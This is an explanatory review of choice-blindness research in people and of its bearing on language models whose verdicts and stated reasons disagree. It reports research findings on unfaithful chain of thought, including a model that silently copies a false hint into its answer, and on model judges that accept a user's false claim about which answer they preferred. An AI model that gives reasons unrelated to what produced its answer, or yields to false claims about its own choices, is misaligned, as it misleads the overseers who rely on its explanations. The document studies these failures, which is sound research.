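# Choice blindness and what it implies when a language model's verdict and reasons disagree

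## What verdicts, reasons and confabulation are

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly extending the text so far. People now use these models to grade essays, review code and choose between rival answers. A model doing this work usually gives a verdict (the choice, label, score or answer) and cited reasons (the considerations it states in support of the verdict). The verdict and the reasons sometimes disagree, although most readers assume that they match.

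Mensa, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose*, gave thirteen models a hundred multiple-choice questions about Italian proverbs. Each question contained the start of a proverb, four invented endings and a fifth option, E, "None of the other answers", which was always correct. An English equivalent would be "Actions speak…" with "at higher volume compared to speech" among the choices. Qwen 3, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, got 113 of 300 attempts wrong. In 14 of those, it reasoned that the answer was E, stated E as its answer, and then gave a different letter.

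In all 14 mismatches that Mensa and colleagues report, Qwen 3's reasoning supported the right answer but the letter it gave was wrong. We can't tell from this count whether the reasoning or the letter is right more often, because the paper reports mismatches only among wrong answers. If Qwen 3 ever argued for a bad ending and then answered E anyway, that attempt was counted as correct and left out of the tally. The more relevant question is whether the verdict or the cited reasons better reflect the computation that produced the answer.

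Psychologists' experiments on choice blindness seem relevant here. An experimenter hands people an option they rejected as though they had picked it. Many don't notice, and go on to explain why they chose it. Researchers have since run versions on language models. The parallel with the proverbs is looser than it looks, because in these experiments the reasons agree with a false verdict, whereas Qwen 3's reasons and verdict disagree. The experiments show how readily people fit reasons to a verdict that isn't theirs, which is at best indirect evidence about what to trust when verdict and reasons disagree.

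### One token at a time

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce the next token, a model takes in the context, which consists of the instructions, the question and everything it has written so far. It passes this text through many layers of arithmetic, computing intermediate numbers called activations, and then gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. A selection rule picks one token, the program adds it to the context, and the process repeats.

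The simplest rule takes the token with the top score. Another common rule is to sample, which means turning the scores into probabilities and drawing at random. The standard conversion is

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

where sᵢ is the score of token i and T, the temperature, controls how far the draw favours high scores. Suppose only two letters are in contention, E with a score of 2 and B with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, E comes up about 73% of the time and B about 27%. At 0.5 the split is 88 to 12. Mensa and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 1, so a model whose scores favoured E could still have produced another letter by bad luck. Nobody knows whether this accounts for any of the 14 mismatches, but it is the dullest explanation available and it deserves to be on the list. Researchers can look for such near misses by reading the scores themselves. The experiments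 in *Reasoning Theater* (2026), for instance, cut a model's reasoning short, opened an answer field, and recorded the scores of the four answer letters whenever these ranked among the twenty likeliest next tokens.

A language model generates its verdict and its reasons by the same process, one token at a time. The difference is their position in the text, which matters because later tokens can depend on earlier ones but not the reverse.

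*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) used a prompt that asked the model for a yes-or-no verdict on whether a piece of code met its requirement, and then for a brief explanation. This is an after-the-fact explanation, which cannot have caused the verdict because the model wrote the verdict first. It may still describe the cause correctly, but the model writes it with the verdict in the context, and text that supports a stated verdict is a natural continuation of it, whether or not the verdict is sound.

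Reasons can influence a model's verdict if the model writes them first. Reasoning written before the final answer is called chain of thought, and it can make a large difference. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, compared it with two kinds of direct answer. When they asked the most accurate of their 36 models for only the answer, chain of thought did better by 2.7 points. When they began the answer for the model and cut it off after a few words, chain of thought did better by 16.0 points. The first comparison makes direct answers look better than they are, because models told not to show their working often show it anyway.

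The text before a verdict can influence it without working as an argument, though. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), models received worked solutions that were correct except that the last line had been changed to give a wrong answer. Mistral-7B followed the wrong last line 98% of the time, and Qwen3-14B 48%. This makes the 14 proverb mismatches odder, because there the model did not follow a last line it had written itself.

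A model can also settle on a verdict before it finishes writing the reasons that precede it. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) tested five reasoning models and found that between 41% and 52% of reasoning tokens come after the first step at which a trial answer matches the final one. This probably overstates how much reasoning follows the model's decision, because an early match may be a lucky guess and the trial answer may change afterwards. But *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) found little trace of the final answer early in the reasoning of a small DeepSeek model. A separate program tried to read the answer from the model's activations. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, it identified the right letter 29.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for always naming the most common letter. By the end, it reached 91.5%. The order of reasons and verdict shows whether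 the reasons could have caused the verdict, but not whether they did.

### Two ways for reasons to fail

Qwen 3's reasoning contradicted its verdict, which a reader could see by comparing the two. A model can also give reasons that support its verdict but played no part in producing it. Readers can't detect this second failure from the text alone, because the reasons are plausible.

A response is textually consistent, rather than contradictory, when its cited reasons, read as an argument, support its stated verdict. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) includes a working test for this in its instructions to an auditing model. If the verdict is that an answer meets a requirement, the explanation must support every part of that requirement. If the verdict is that the answer fails, the explanation only has to identify one part that is missing or contradicted. An explanation too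 vague to support either verdict counts as inconsistent. The test requires only the text. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o check code reviews in a similar way and found contradictions in the output of all five models they tried.

Judging whether a model's reasons contradict its verdict requires reading the whole argument. Ekekezie (2026), in *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?*, asked models to settle disputes over the word "previous". For example, a patient takes 20 mg of a drug, up from 15 mg, and a draft plan proposes 25 mg. If the increase goes badly, the previous dose to return to is 20 mg, but the "Previous Dose" field in the patient's record contains 15 mg. In one such trial, the model wrote that returning to the current value would be correct in a real deployment, but still ruled against the draft that recommended it, saying that the draft's wording clashed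 with the labels. The model's reasons were consistent with its verdict, though mistaken, because it raised a consideration against the verdict and then overrode it. Someone who read only the first half of the argument would see a contradiction. Ekekezie had another model sort such rationales by which reading of "previous" had governed the verdict. Because the sorting relied on the written rationales, it describes the model's arguments but doesn't establish what happened in its activations.

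Faithfulness is the degree to which cited reasons match what caused the verdict. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for it. The stated steps must be causally relevant, so if you can replace a step with its negation and get the same answer, that step had no effect. The conclusion must depend on the reasoning. The account must be complete, which means including every critical cause but not necessarily every computation. And the reasoning should be sound by ordinary standards such as logic. Soundness fits awkwardly with the other conditions, as Barez and colleagues partly concede, because a model can reason badly and report its bad reasoning accurately.

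Their running example is a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. A model asked for the perimeter works out a hypotenuse of 13 and adds the sides to get 30. If the prompt includes a false hint that the three sides sum to 32, the model may copy 32 into its last step and give that as its answer without mentioning the hint. The hint changed the answer, though the written steps look much as they did before.

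The two properties can vary independently. Reasons can even contradict the verdict and still be faithful, if something goes wrong between the computation and the record of its result. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a run in which a language-model judge (a model that grades or compares answers) marked another model's replies to trivia questions. The first results showed 190 answers correct, 10 retracted and none incorrect, an implausibly high score for such a small model. The script that collected the verdicts had searched for the string CORRECT, which also appears in INCORRECT, so it counted INCORRECT verdicts as correct.

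| | Reasons support the verdict | Reasons contradict the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasons match the cause** | A model computes a hypotenuse of 13 and a perimeter of 30, and changing the steps changes the answer. | A script records a judge's INCORRECT as CORRECT. Any accurate reasons the judge gave now clash with the recorded verdict. |
| **Reasons do not match the cause** | A model adds 36 and 59 partly by a kind of lookup table, then describes carrying the one (Barez and colleagues). | A model states a hypotenuse of 16, then uses 13 without comment and answers 30. The stated step would have given 33 (Barez and colleagues). |

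The sum in the lower left comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. The tracing was necessary because the model's account of carrying digits correctly describes a way to add 36 and 59, so the text alone can't show whether the model used that method.

The proverb mismatches belong in the right-hand column, but it is unclear which row they belong in. Perhaps the reasoning reflected a computation that favoured E, and the final letter was a slip. Or perhaps another computation, which the model never wrote down, favoured a different ending all along and determined the answer only at the last moment. A contradiction between the reasons and the verdict shows that something is wrong, but not which of the two to discard.

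### Whether a verdict is right and what produced it

Someone who asks a model why its answer to 36 + 59 is 95 may want a justification, which shows that the answer is correct, or a causal explanation, which describes how the model produced it. Carrying the one is an excellent justification but a poor causal explanation of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer. You can check the justification with pencil and paper, but to check a causal explanation you have to intervene on the model or its input, or examine its activations.

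Textual consistency guarantees neither. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had people and twelve language-model judges compare 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. In one part of the study, the model judges wrote their reasons before each verdict, and those reasons could agree with the verdict even when the verdict disagreed with the human preferences. Human preference is only a stand-in for correctness, but a judge's reasons can likewise agree with a verdict that is wrong.

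Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, found a related split in two engineering tasks. When tuning a compiler, models often chose actions that worked but misidentified why they worked. When tuning the settings of a learning algorithm, they often diagnosed the problem correctly but failed to fix it. Their explanations were coherent in both tasks. By "grounded" he means grounded in the outside world, so a grounded explanation might still be unfaithful to the model's own computation. He comes closer to the idea of faithfulness when he asks for a "basing relation", epistemology's term for the link between an action or belief and the reasons it is actually based on.

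### Nisbett and Wilson's stockings

People had this trouble long before machines did. The standard reference is a paper by two University of Michigan psychologists, Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their studies, which they presented to passers-by as a consumer survey, 52 people examined four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row, said which was the best quality, and then said why. The four pairs were identical. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. (The psychologists hadn't gone looking for this. They had been trying, without success, to influence people through the smell of the garments.)

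Nobody cited position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether it might have mattered, almost everyone said no. Psychologists call this confabulation: giving a false account of one's reasons without intending to deceive. The shoppers belong in the lower left of the table, because better quality is a good reason to choose a pair of stockings but can't explain a preference among identical pairs.

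Nisbett and Wilson propose that people asked for their reasons infer what would plausibly cause such a response, rather than consulting a memory of the process. They base this inference on the rules and assumptions of their culture or on what they have seen go together before. Knit, sheerness and weave sound like more plausible reasons for liking stockings than their place on a table. On this view, people are often right about their reasons, because the plausible cause is often the real one.

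A further experiment, by Nisbett and Bellows, tested the theory more strictly. Women read a job applicant's file in which five details varied, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee during the interview. They rated her on four qualities and said how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect someone's judgement. On intelligence, the raters' accounts correlated .94 with the true effects, but the outsiders' guesses correlated .98, so the raters' accuracy need not have come from self-knowledge. On how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she seemed, the raters' accounts were very inaccurate (correlations of −.31, .14 and .11), and the outsiders did no better. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report shows awareness only if it beats what an outsider could have guessed. This demanding standard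 is also a good one for language models, because they are trained on a great deal of text about what usually causes what.

The stockings study supports less than people have since claimed. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that a factor which tips a choice need not be its most important cause. They also did not claim that people could never report accurately on such processes. A more recent critique, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that sceptical readings of the case confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself. A shopper might truthfully report comparing the pairs and finding the last one sheerest, without knowing what biased the comparison. This is a fair objection to the claim that introspection is worthless, but it is less useful for judging faithfulness, which requires knowing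 what caused the choice.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) applies an idea similar to Nisbett and Wilson's theory to language models. Six models tried to identify a teenager's writing, and in 603 sessions the researchers then revealed the correct answer and asked for an explanation. In only four explanations did the model blame the text or the set-up. The paper concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a readout of the process behind the judgement. That may well be right, but counting the kinds of excuse a model offers does not establish what caused its errors. Researchers would need a case in which they know the stated reason is false, as with the identical stockings.

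The shoppers had made the choices they were explaining. Later experimenters got people to explain choices they hadn't made, most famously by swapping photographs of faces so that people defended one they had turned down.

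## How people justify choices they did not make

The stockings study showed that position swayed shoppers as a group, but not whether it had swayed any particular shopper. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) solved this problem by handing people an option they had just turned down and asking why they had chosen it. Any reason people gave could not be why they chose that option, because they had not chosen it.

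### The card trick

The researchers showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces. For each pair, the experimenter held up both photographs and the participant pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid both photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. For six of the pairs, the experimenter also asked the participant to explain the choice.

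On three of those six, the participant picked up the face they had not chosen. Behind each photograph, the experimenter had hidden a second card showing the other woman. He slid this card across and covered the original with his sleeve. The face was out of sight for about two seconds.

Two people noticed the trick because the experimenter fumbled it, and the researchers excluded them. The other 118 went through 354 swaps in total and pointed out 46, or 13%.

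Some people may have noticed a swap without saying so, so an interviewer later asked them increasingly pointed questions and finally explained the trick. Anyone who then claimed to have noticed could go through the photographs and pick out the swapped ones. The researchers credited correct picks even when the person had also picked photographs that nobody had swapped. By this generous count, people detected at most 26% of the swaps. Nearly all the extra detections came late in the interview, and only one came from asking whether anything had seemed odd.

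The women in each pair did not look much alike. Independent raters gave one set of pairs an average of 5.7 out of 10 for similarity and the other 3.4, but people were no better at detecting swaps in the less similar set. People with unlimited time to look detected slightly more swaps than those with two or five seconds, but even with the less similar faces they caught no more than 27% on the spot.

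The interviewer also asked people who had just shown no sign of noticing three swaps whether they would notice one in a hypothetical experiment like this one, and 84% said they would. They had no reason to expect a swap, though, and the researchers had no doubt that most people told to look for swaps would have seen them immediately.

### What people said about the wrong face

People explained choices they had not made with as much emotion, detail and certainty as choices they had made, according to three raters who scored each explanation from 1 to 5 without knowing which ones followed a swap of the faces. The length of the explanations, the amount of laughter, and the number of people who could give no reason at all did not differ either. The one difference was that people commented more on their own choice after a swap, typically by questioning their motives, but they did so in only 5%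 of cases.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) made a more detailed comparison in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*. They collected 391 usable explanations, 163 of them about swapped faces, from 80 new participants. They compared the explanations about swapped faces with the rest on more than thirty measures, including hedges, pauses, pronouns and word length. In one condition, the experimenter encouraged people to keep talking for up to a minute, in case longer explanations revealed differences.

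There were two differences, both in the long explanations. Nouns made up 7.8% of the words after a swap and 8.9% otherwise, and positive adjectives made up 3.7% and 4.7%. Thirty tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce one or two such differences by chance. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to below 0.17%. The two results had p-values of 1.9% and 1.6%, so neither is significant after the correction. The same methods found more than twenty differences between men's and women's explanations, so they were sensitive enough to detect some differences.

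Similar wording doesn't show which explanations were false, so the 2005 researchers also compared what people said with the two photographs. Some people cited a feature that only the swapped face had. One said she had chosen a woman for her dark hair, but the woman she had pointed to was blonde. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) describes another participant who liked the earrings, although the face originally chosen had none. These explanations cannot describe the original choice, so they are clear cases of confabulation, provided that the speaker had not noticed the swap.

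Other people gave a reason that fitted only the face they had first picked. One said "because she smiled" about a woman who looked solemn. The researchers could not classify many explanations, such as "she has a nice face", because they fitted both photographs. They matched an explanation to one of the faces only if all the raters agreed.

The remark about the smile is the closest parallel in these experiments to Qwen 3's answers on the proverbs, where the reasons contradicted the verdict. The person's reason reflected their original choice, but the card they were holding was not the one they had chosen. We know this only because the experimenter had swapped the card. Nobody swapped Qwen 3's letter, so we can't infer in the same way that the verdict is the faulty part when its verdict and reasons disagree.

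This way of sorting explanations also works only when the photographs have been swapped. If a woman picks the blonde, is handed that same photograph, and says she loves blondes, researchers can't tell from the photographs whether she is remembering her reason or making one up.

### Jam, morals and votes

In a commentary on the 2006 paper by Johansson and colleagues, the psychologists James Moore and Patrick Haggard objected that the choice was "decidedly unimportant". People had little at stake in which stranger was prettier, so inventing a reason was easier than accepting that something had gone wrong. They suggested moral decisions as a better test.

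The Lund researchers first replied with a study of jam and tea. At a supermarket stall, they asked shoppers to sample two jams and two teas and say which of each they preferred. Shoppers then sampled their choice again and explained it, but a concealed chamber in the jars let the experimenter switch the contents beforehand. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the switch was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, or between mango tea and tea smelling of Pernod, they detected no more than a fifth at the time and fewer than half by any count.

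In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg tested choice blindness on moral attitudes, a weightier subject than faces or jam. They used a survey that altered people's answers, and reported that participants would reverse moral attitudes they had stated moments earlier.

The group's most ambitious test took place in the streets of Malmö and Lund, a few weeks before the 2010 Swedish general election. Hall and colleagues published it in full in 2013, but the figures here come from Johansson and colleagues' 2011 chapter. People said how they intended to vote, then marked how far they agreed with twelve statements that divided the left and right coalitions, such as whether to raise the tax on petrol. As they answered, the experimenter secretly filled in a matching slip that leaned the other way, then stuck it over the original answers. Participants explained some of the altered answers, added up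 their score with the experimenter, explained the total, and stated their voting intention again.

Participants noticed 20% of the altered answers, and those who noticed nearly always assumed that they had misread the question. For 91% of participants, the final score favored the coalition opposed to the one they had started with. Afterwards, 10% switched their intended vote to the other coalition, and another 22% went from firm support to undecided.

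The researchers conclude that more than half of their participants were open to changing sides. That total includes people who only became less sure and about 12% who were undecided throughout, so the 32% who abandoned a coalition is the more informative figure. That share is still large, but it measures intentions stated minutes later, not votes.

Smaller choices show the same effect. In another experiment in the chapter, people saw the same pairs of faces a second time. They repeated their original choice in 93% of unswapped cases but only 56% of swapped ones. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the swap removed most of the original preference.

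Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, tested how long such a shift lasts. They ran a computer version of the experiment with 32 people in Singapore and measured how much more attractive participants rated the face they had chosen than the one they had rejected. The gap was 0.91 standard deviations when they had explained their real choice and 0.38 when they had explained a swapped one. About two weeks later, among the 25 who rated the faces again, the gaps were 0.58 and 0.55, and the effect of the swap had disappeared.

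Even a temporary shift in preference makes it harder to dismiss people's explanations as confabulation. Someone who says that a swapped face has lovely eyes may sincerely think so by then. Her remark is false as an account of why she pointed at the other photograph, but it may still be a good justification for liking this one.

### Noticing without saying so

In most of these studies, a swap counts as detected only if the participant says something. Moore and Haggard pointed out in 2006 that a participant might notice the swap and politely carry on.

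Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) designed two experiments to detect this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. They moved the task to a computer and showed each picture for five seconds before participants had to explain their choice, while an eye-tracker measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. At the end, they revealed that they had swapped some pictures and asked participants to identify the affected pairs on a sheet showing all thirty. The first experiment used colour photographs, and the second used black-and-white faces, as in the original study.

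In the first experiment, participants pointed out 185 of the 328 swaps as they happened. They later identified 115 of the 138 that they had clearly let pass. Ten of the 41 participants never mentioned a swap while explaining their choices, yet later identified an average of 6.7 of their eight swaps. Nine of these ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, so they were playing along rather than confabulating. One had reacted to the first two swaps with surprise ("Huh? I did not choose that") and then gave reasons for the choice anyway.

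The result was weaker for faces. People identified only 20 of the 68 swaps they had not objected to, and more than a third of all the pairs they picked out had not been swapped.

Earlier studies had found a similar gap between what people say at the time and what they say later. Taya and colleagues asked participants about problems after the task, and twelve who had not mentioned the swaps until then reported them. Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues (2014), in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, asked pupils aged 11 to 16 to choose between items such as classroom chairs, and swapped one of each pupil's choices.

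| Study | What the experimenters swapped | Detected at the time | Counting later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues, 2005 | Printed photographs of faces | 13% of swaps | At most 26% of swaps |
| Taya and colleagues | Faces on a screen | 17% of swaps, by 38% of people | 75% of people noticed at least one |
| Sauerland and colleagues, ages 11 to 16 | Pictures of classroom chairs | About 10% of swaps | 55% to 58% of swaps |
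| Grassi and colleagues, first experiment | Colour photographs on a screen | 56% of swaps | 92% of swaps |
| Grassi and colleagues, second experiment | Faces on a screen | 60% of swaps | 72% of swaps |

The last column probably overstates how much people noticed at the time. Once people know that some of their choices were swapped, they can work out which ones by remembering what they originally picked, even if they suspected nothing before.

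An experiment on memory suggests that people often could do this. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had 88 people rate how sympathetic twenty faces looked on a ten-point scale. They then showed people their ratings again, with three of them moved by three points. People objected to 40.5% of the changes. Later, after learning that the researchers had altered some ratings, they recalled the original exactly in 52.3% of the cases they had detected and 42.7% of the cases they had not, a difference that was not statistically significant. They gave the altered rating as their own only 2.7% of the time. Sagana and colleagues conclude that forgetting can't fully explain choice blindness, since the memory is often there when people fail to object. (Some of their silent participants may have noticed too, of course.)

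Pupil size is better evidence than the later reports because it was measured during the task. Grassi and colleagues found that pupils widened more after swaps than after real choices, even when people didn't point out the swap. With the faces, pupils widened even when people also failed to identify the swap afterwards. Pupil size alone can't show whether those people noticed the swap and then forgot it, or whether their pupils responded to a mismatch they never became aware of. Pärnamets and colleagues, a team that includes the Lund researchers, had found similar widening in 2023 and suggested that it reflected mental effort without awareness.

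The Lund researchers have further replies to the charge that people notice and keep quiet. By late 2006 they had tested almost 500 people, and many were astonished to learn about the swaps. Their astonishment, like the confidence of the 84%, is hard to reconcile with people having noticed all along. The card trick and the computer version also differ in how readily people reported the swaps when asked. When Grassi and colleagues asked whether there had been anything special about the first experiment, before explaining it, 30 of 41 people mentioned the swaps. A similar question in 2005 produced only one new detection.

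Their second reply is that people who care more about approval are no more likely to miss swaps. Sauerland and colleagues, for instance, found no significant correlation between detection and scores on a social desirability questionnaire among the adolescents they tested. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because someone who thinks the wrong picture is part of the task can go along with it without an unusual desire for approval.

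The third reply is that people's later preferences shift towards the swapped option, as if they believed they had chosen it. But Sagana and colleagues point out that earlier studies also found this shift in people who had detected the swap.

Silent noticing is therefore common when the pictures are distinctive and a computer does the swapping. It has not been shown to explain most of the misses in the card trick, and Grassi and colleagues accept that their results may not fully apply there. A person who sees a card slide across a table has good reason to believe it is the one they pointed to, whereas a wrong picture on a screen could be a software bug.

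### Whether people know their own reasons

The 2005 paper raises the possibility that people also invent their explanations for choices they did make. Explanations of real and swapped choices are so alike that the same process may produce both. On this view, the paper states, "Confabulation could be seen to be the norm". It calls this reading radical and does not commit to it.

Similar wording is not enough to show that two explanations have a similar origin. Johansson and colleagues themselves mention research on lying in which untrained people told true texts from false ones at about chance, and carefully tuned software was right only 60% to 65% of the time. Liars, unlike honest people, know they are making things up, yet the two groups' wording barely differs.

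Even if one process produces explanations of both real and swapped choices, its explanations of real choices might still be true. Inferred reasons are often right, as Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. After a swap, the inference goes wrong because the experimenter has given the participant the wrong face to reason from.

There is good evidence that people make inferences of this kind about what they chose. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 80 people used a mouse to pick the more attractive of two faces hidden behind card backs. Sometimes the computer swapped the faces, and sometimes it dragged the cursor to the wrong card. People could press a button to say they preferred the other face, so they could easily reject a result without accusing anyone.

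People accepted 77% of the swapped faces when the cursor had moved normally. In another condition, the computer swapped the faces and also sent the cursor to the wrong card, so the person still saw the face they wanted. People rejected it 59% of the time. Politeness can't explain this, because accepting a face they liked would have been easier. They seem to have reasoned that the cursor had gone to the wrong place, so this must be the wrong face.

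Moore, who co-wrote the 2006 commentary with Haggard, also co-wrote the cursor study. In the commentary, they had argued that people generally know what they have done, even when they are confused about why. The cursor experiment shows that people can also be wrong about what they have done. But they were rarely wrong unless the mouse malfunctioned. When it worked normally, they rejected the result only 1.6% of the time.

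Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the swaps but had an interviewer guide some participants through a detailed description of how they had made their choice. These participants detected the swaps far more often than the others. So people who miss a swap may still be able to recall how they chose, and an offhand "why did you pick her?" may be a poor way to prompt that recall. But detecting a swap requires only knowing which face you picked. You could describe the moment of choice in vivid detail and still be wrong about what decided it, as the stocking shoppers were.

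The Lund researchers make a more modest claim than the radical reading. In their reply to Moore and Haggard, they wrote that their results suggest that introspections about "(some forms of) decisions may (sometimes) be confabulatory". The evidence supports a claim of about that strength.

### What a good justification is worth

Suppose someone gives you a fluent explanation that fits the option in their hand. Bayes' rule says how far this should raise your confidence that they chose it:

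odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(J | they chose it) / P(J | they did not)

where J is a fitting explanation with no sign that anything is amiss. In the 2005 experiment people explained three real choices and three swapped ones, so the odds beforehand are even. Assume, generously, that every explanation of a real choice counts as J. Count as J, too, the explanations of the 87% of swaps that people let pass at the time. The ratio is then 1 / 0.87, or about 1.15, and the probability that the choice was real rises from 50% to 53%. The same sum for Grassi and colleagues' colour photographs, where people let 44% of swaps pass, gives about 70%.

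The dispute over silent noticing doesn't affect this calculation, because a listener hears the same plausible reasons whether the speaker missed the swap or noticed it and played along.

Hardly anyone tampers with jam in a supermarket, so a shopper who praises her jam almost certainly chose it. But the reason to believe she chose it is almost entirely that tampering is rare, and her praise adds little evidence.

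Her praise is even weaker evidence of why she chose it. People in these experiments gave reasons based on whatever they could see, including earrings on a woman they had turned down. They could do the same for an option they had chosen, so the reason would fit whether or not it had influenced the choice.

These experiments don't show that people's reasons are generally false. After a swap, participants are asked why they chose a face they didn't choose, so no answer can be true. The experiments therefore can't measure how often people give the true reason when there is one. To measure that, researchers need choices whose causes they already know. In some studies of this kind, people report quite accurately how much weight they gave each consideration.

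## Swapped preferences in human annotators and language-model judges

Developers train language models partly on people's preferences. An annotator picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to score answers in line with these picks, and then trains the language model to write answers that score well. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, assumes that each pick reflects the annotator's real preference. Wenbin Wu (2026) tested that assumption by swapping annotators' picks, and then tried a similar manipulation on language-model judges, which could replace the annotators.

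### Two hundred swaps

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person compared 20 pairs of short chatbot answers. After ten of the picks, Wu showed them one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked them to justify the choice in writing. In four of those ten cases, the answer shown was the one they had rejected. They couldn't see the other answer or the label A or B, so they could check the answer only against their memory.

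They let 182 of the 200 swaps (91%) pass without objecting. People in the 2005 face experiment let 87% pass at the time of the swap.

Wu's sample of 50 people is small, but the main problem is that the 95% confidence interval for the share of swaps that drew no objection, 86% to 94%, treats the 200 swaps as independent even though each person contributed four. In the worst case, each person would have noticed either all four of their swaps or none. That would leave only 50 independent observations and widen the interval to about 80% to 96%. Even then, most swaps would have passed without an objection.

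The definition of a detected swap matters more. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said that the displayed answer was not the one they had picked. Someone who wrote that the answer was bad counted as having missed the swap, although people would not normally write this about an answer they had just chosen. The page also rejected justifications that were too short or repetitive, so a paid participant who suspected a fault still had to write something. Some of the 182 may have noticed the swap and played along, as many participants did with Grassi and colleagues' colour photographs.

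### Reasons that still fitted the original choice

Wu also had four language models compare each justification with the answer the person had picked and the answer on the screen, to find out where its content came from. The models sorted each justification into one of four categories. The results then went through a manual check and a second round of review.

| Category | Share of 200 swaps | What the person wrote | Example |
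|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 9.0% | That the answer on the screen was not their pick | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Recall | 34.5% | Reasons that fit the answer they had picked | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
| Accepted | 21.0% | Reasons that fit the answer on the screen | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Generic | 35.5% | Praise that could fit either answer | "Good response. I like it" |

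The accepted justifications are the classic case of choice blindness. In the example, only the answer on the screen contained a list of steps.

In the recall cases, participants praised details found only in the answer they had originally picked, although the page showed the other answer as their choice. Of the 111 justifications that were specific enough to trace to one answer and did not mention a swap, 69 fitted the original pick and 42 fitted the swapped one. In this group, people's reasons were therefore a better guide to their original choice than the displayed verdict was.

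Like the remark about the solemn woman's smile, these cases resemble Qwen 3's proverb answers, and the count seems to favour the reasons. But the experimenter made every verdict on a swapped page false. Outside the experiment, swaps are rare and mismatches have other causes. Suppose that one pick in a hundred has been swapped, and that 5% of justifications for unswapped picks also seem to describe the wrong answer, because the writer muddled the two or the rater misread. The share of mismatches that come from swaps is then

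0.01 × 0.345 / (0.01 × 0.345 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 6.5%

and the verdict is sound in the other 93.5%. Both assumptions are invented, but researchers could replace the 5% with a real figure. Wu's participants also justified 300 unswapped picks, and sorting those in the same way would show how often a mismatch appears when nobody has tampered with anything.

The size of the recall category is also uncertain. The second round of review covered only the justifications sorted as accepted, so it could shrink that category but not the recall category. It reclassified 13 justifications. If all 13 moved to recall, the count before that review was 56 to 55, a lead of only one for the reasons.

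Participants may also miss the swap because they aren't paying attention. Someone being paid to work through 20 pairs may type a justification without rereading the page, in which case they haven't been fooled about their choice. This is less likely in the face experiment, where participants had to pick up the photograph.

Remembering the original answer would not guarantee that the reasons are faithful. The person who mentioned Columbus remembered what the chosen answer contained, but may not have chosen it because of that extra detail.

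### Telling a model that it preferred the other answer

In the second experiment, Wu gave the same kind of comparison to fifteen models from eight developers, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. Each model judged 200 pairs of answers, picking one from each pair and explaining why. The user then replied calmly, "Great, so you preferred", and named the answer the model had rejected.

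Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials (three out of 200). The rates for the other six ranged from 4.1% to about a third.

Comparing these figures with the 91% for people doesn't show that models are better at recognizing their own choices, because the tasks are too different. The model's first reply, including its verdict and the argument for it, was still in its context. Wu's human participants had no such record, and would presumably have objected far more often if they had been given a transcript of their choices.

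Small differences between the models also mean little. GPT-4o-mini, one of the fifteen, classified the replies as detected, accepted or ambiguous. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified them again, the two agreed on 95.8%. The remaining 4.2% is larger than the acceptance rates of nine of the models. Content moderation also removed 31% of the trials for Cohere's Command-A, and those trials may differ from the rest.

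Wu removed the reasoning models' chain of thought, leaving only their visible replies. The results therefore can't show whether a model that accepted the false statement had first identified it as false in its reasoning and decided not to challenge it. In their work with people, Grassi and colleagues could use pupil size and answers to later questions as evidence of detection.

### Looking up the answer or monitoring oneself

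A model can correct the user by checking its earlier reply in the transcript. It might also do so by monitoring itself, which would require some access to its own preference beyond what the transcript records. Wu tried to distinguish between the two by removing the reasoning from the model's first reply. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted 51.7% of the false statements, up from 1.5%. Wu concludes that models detect the swap by shallow text matching rather than genuine self-monitoring.

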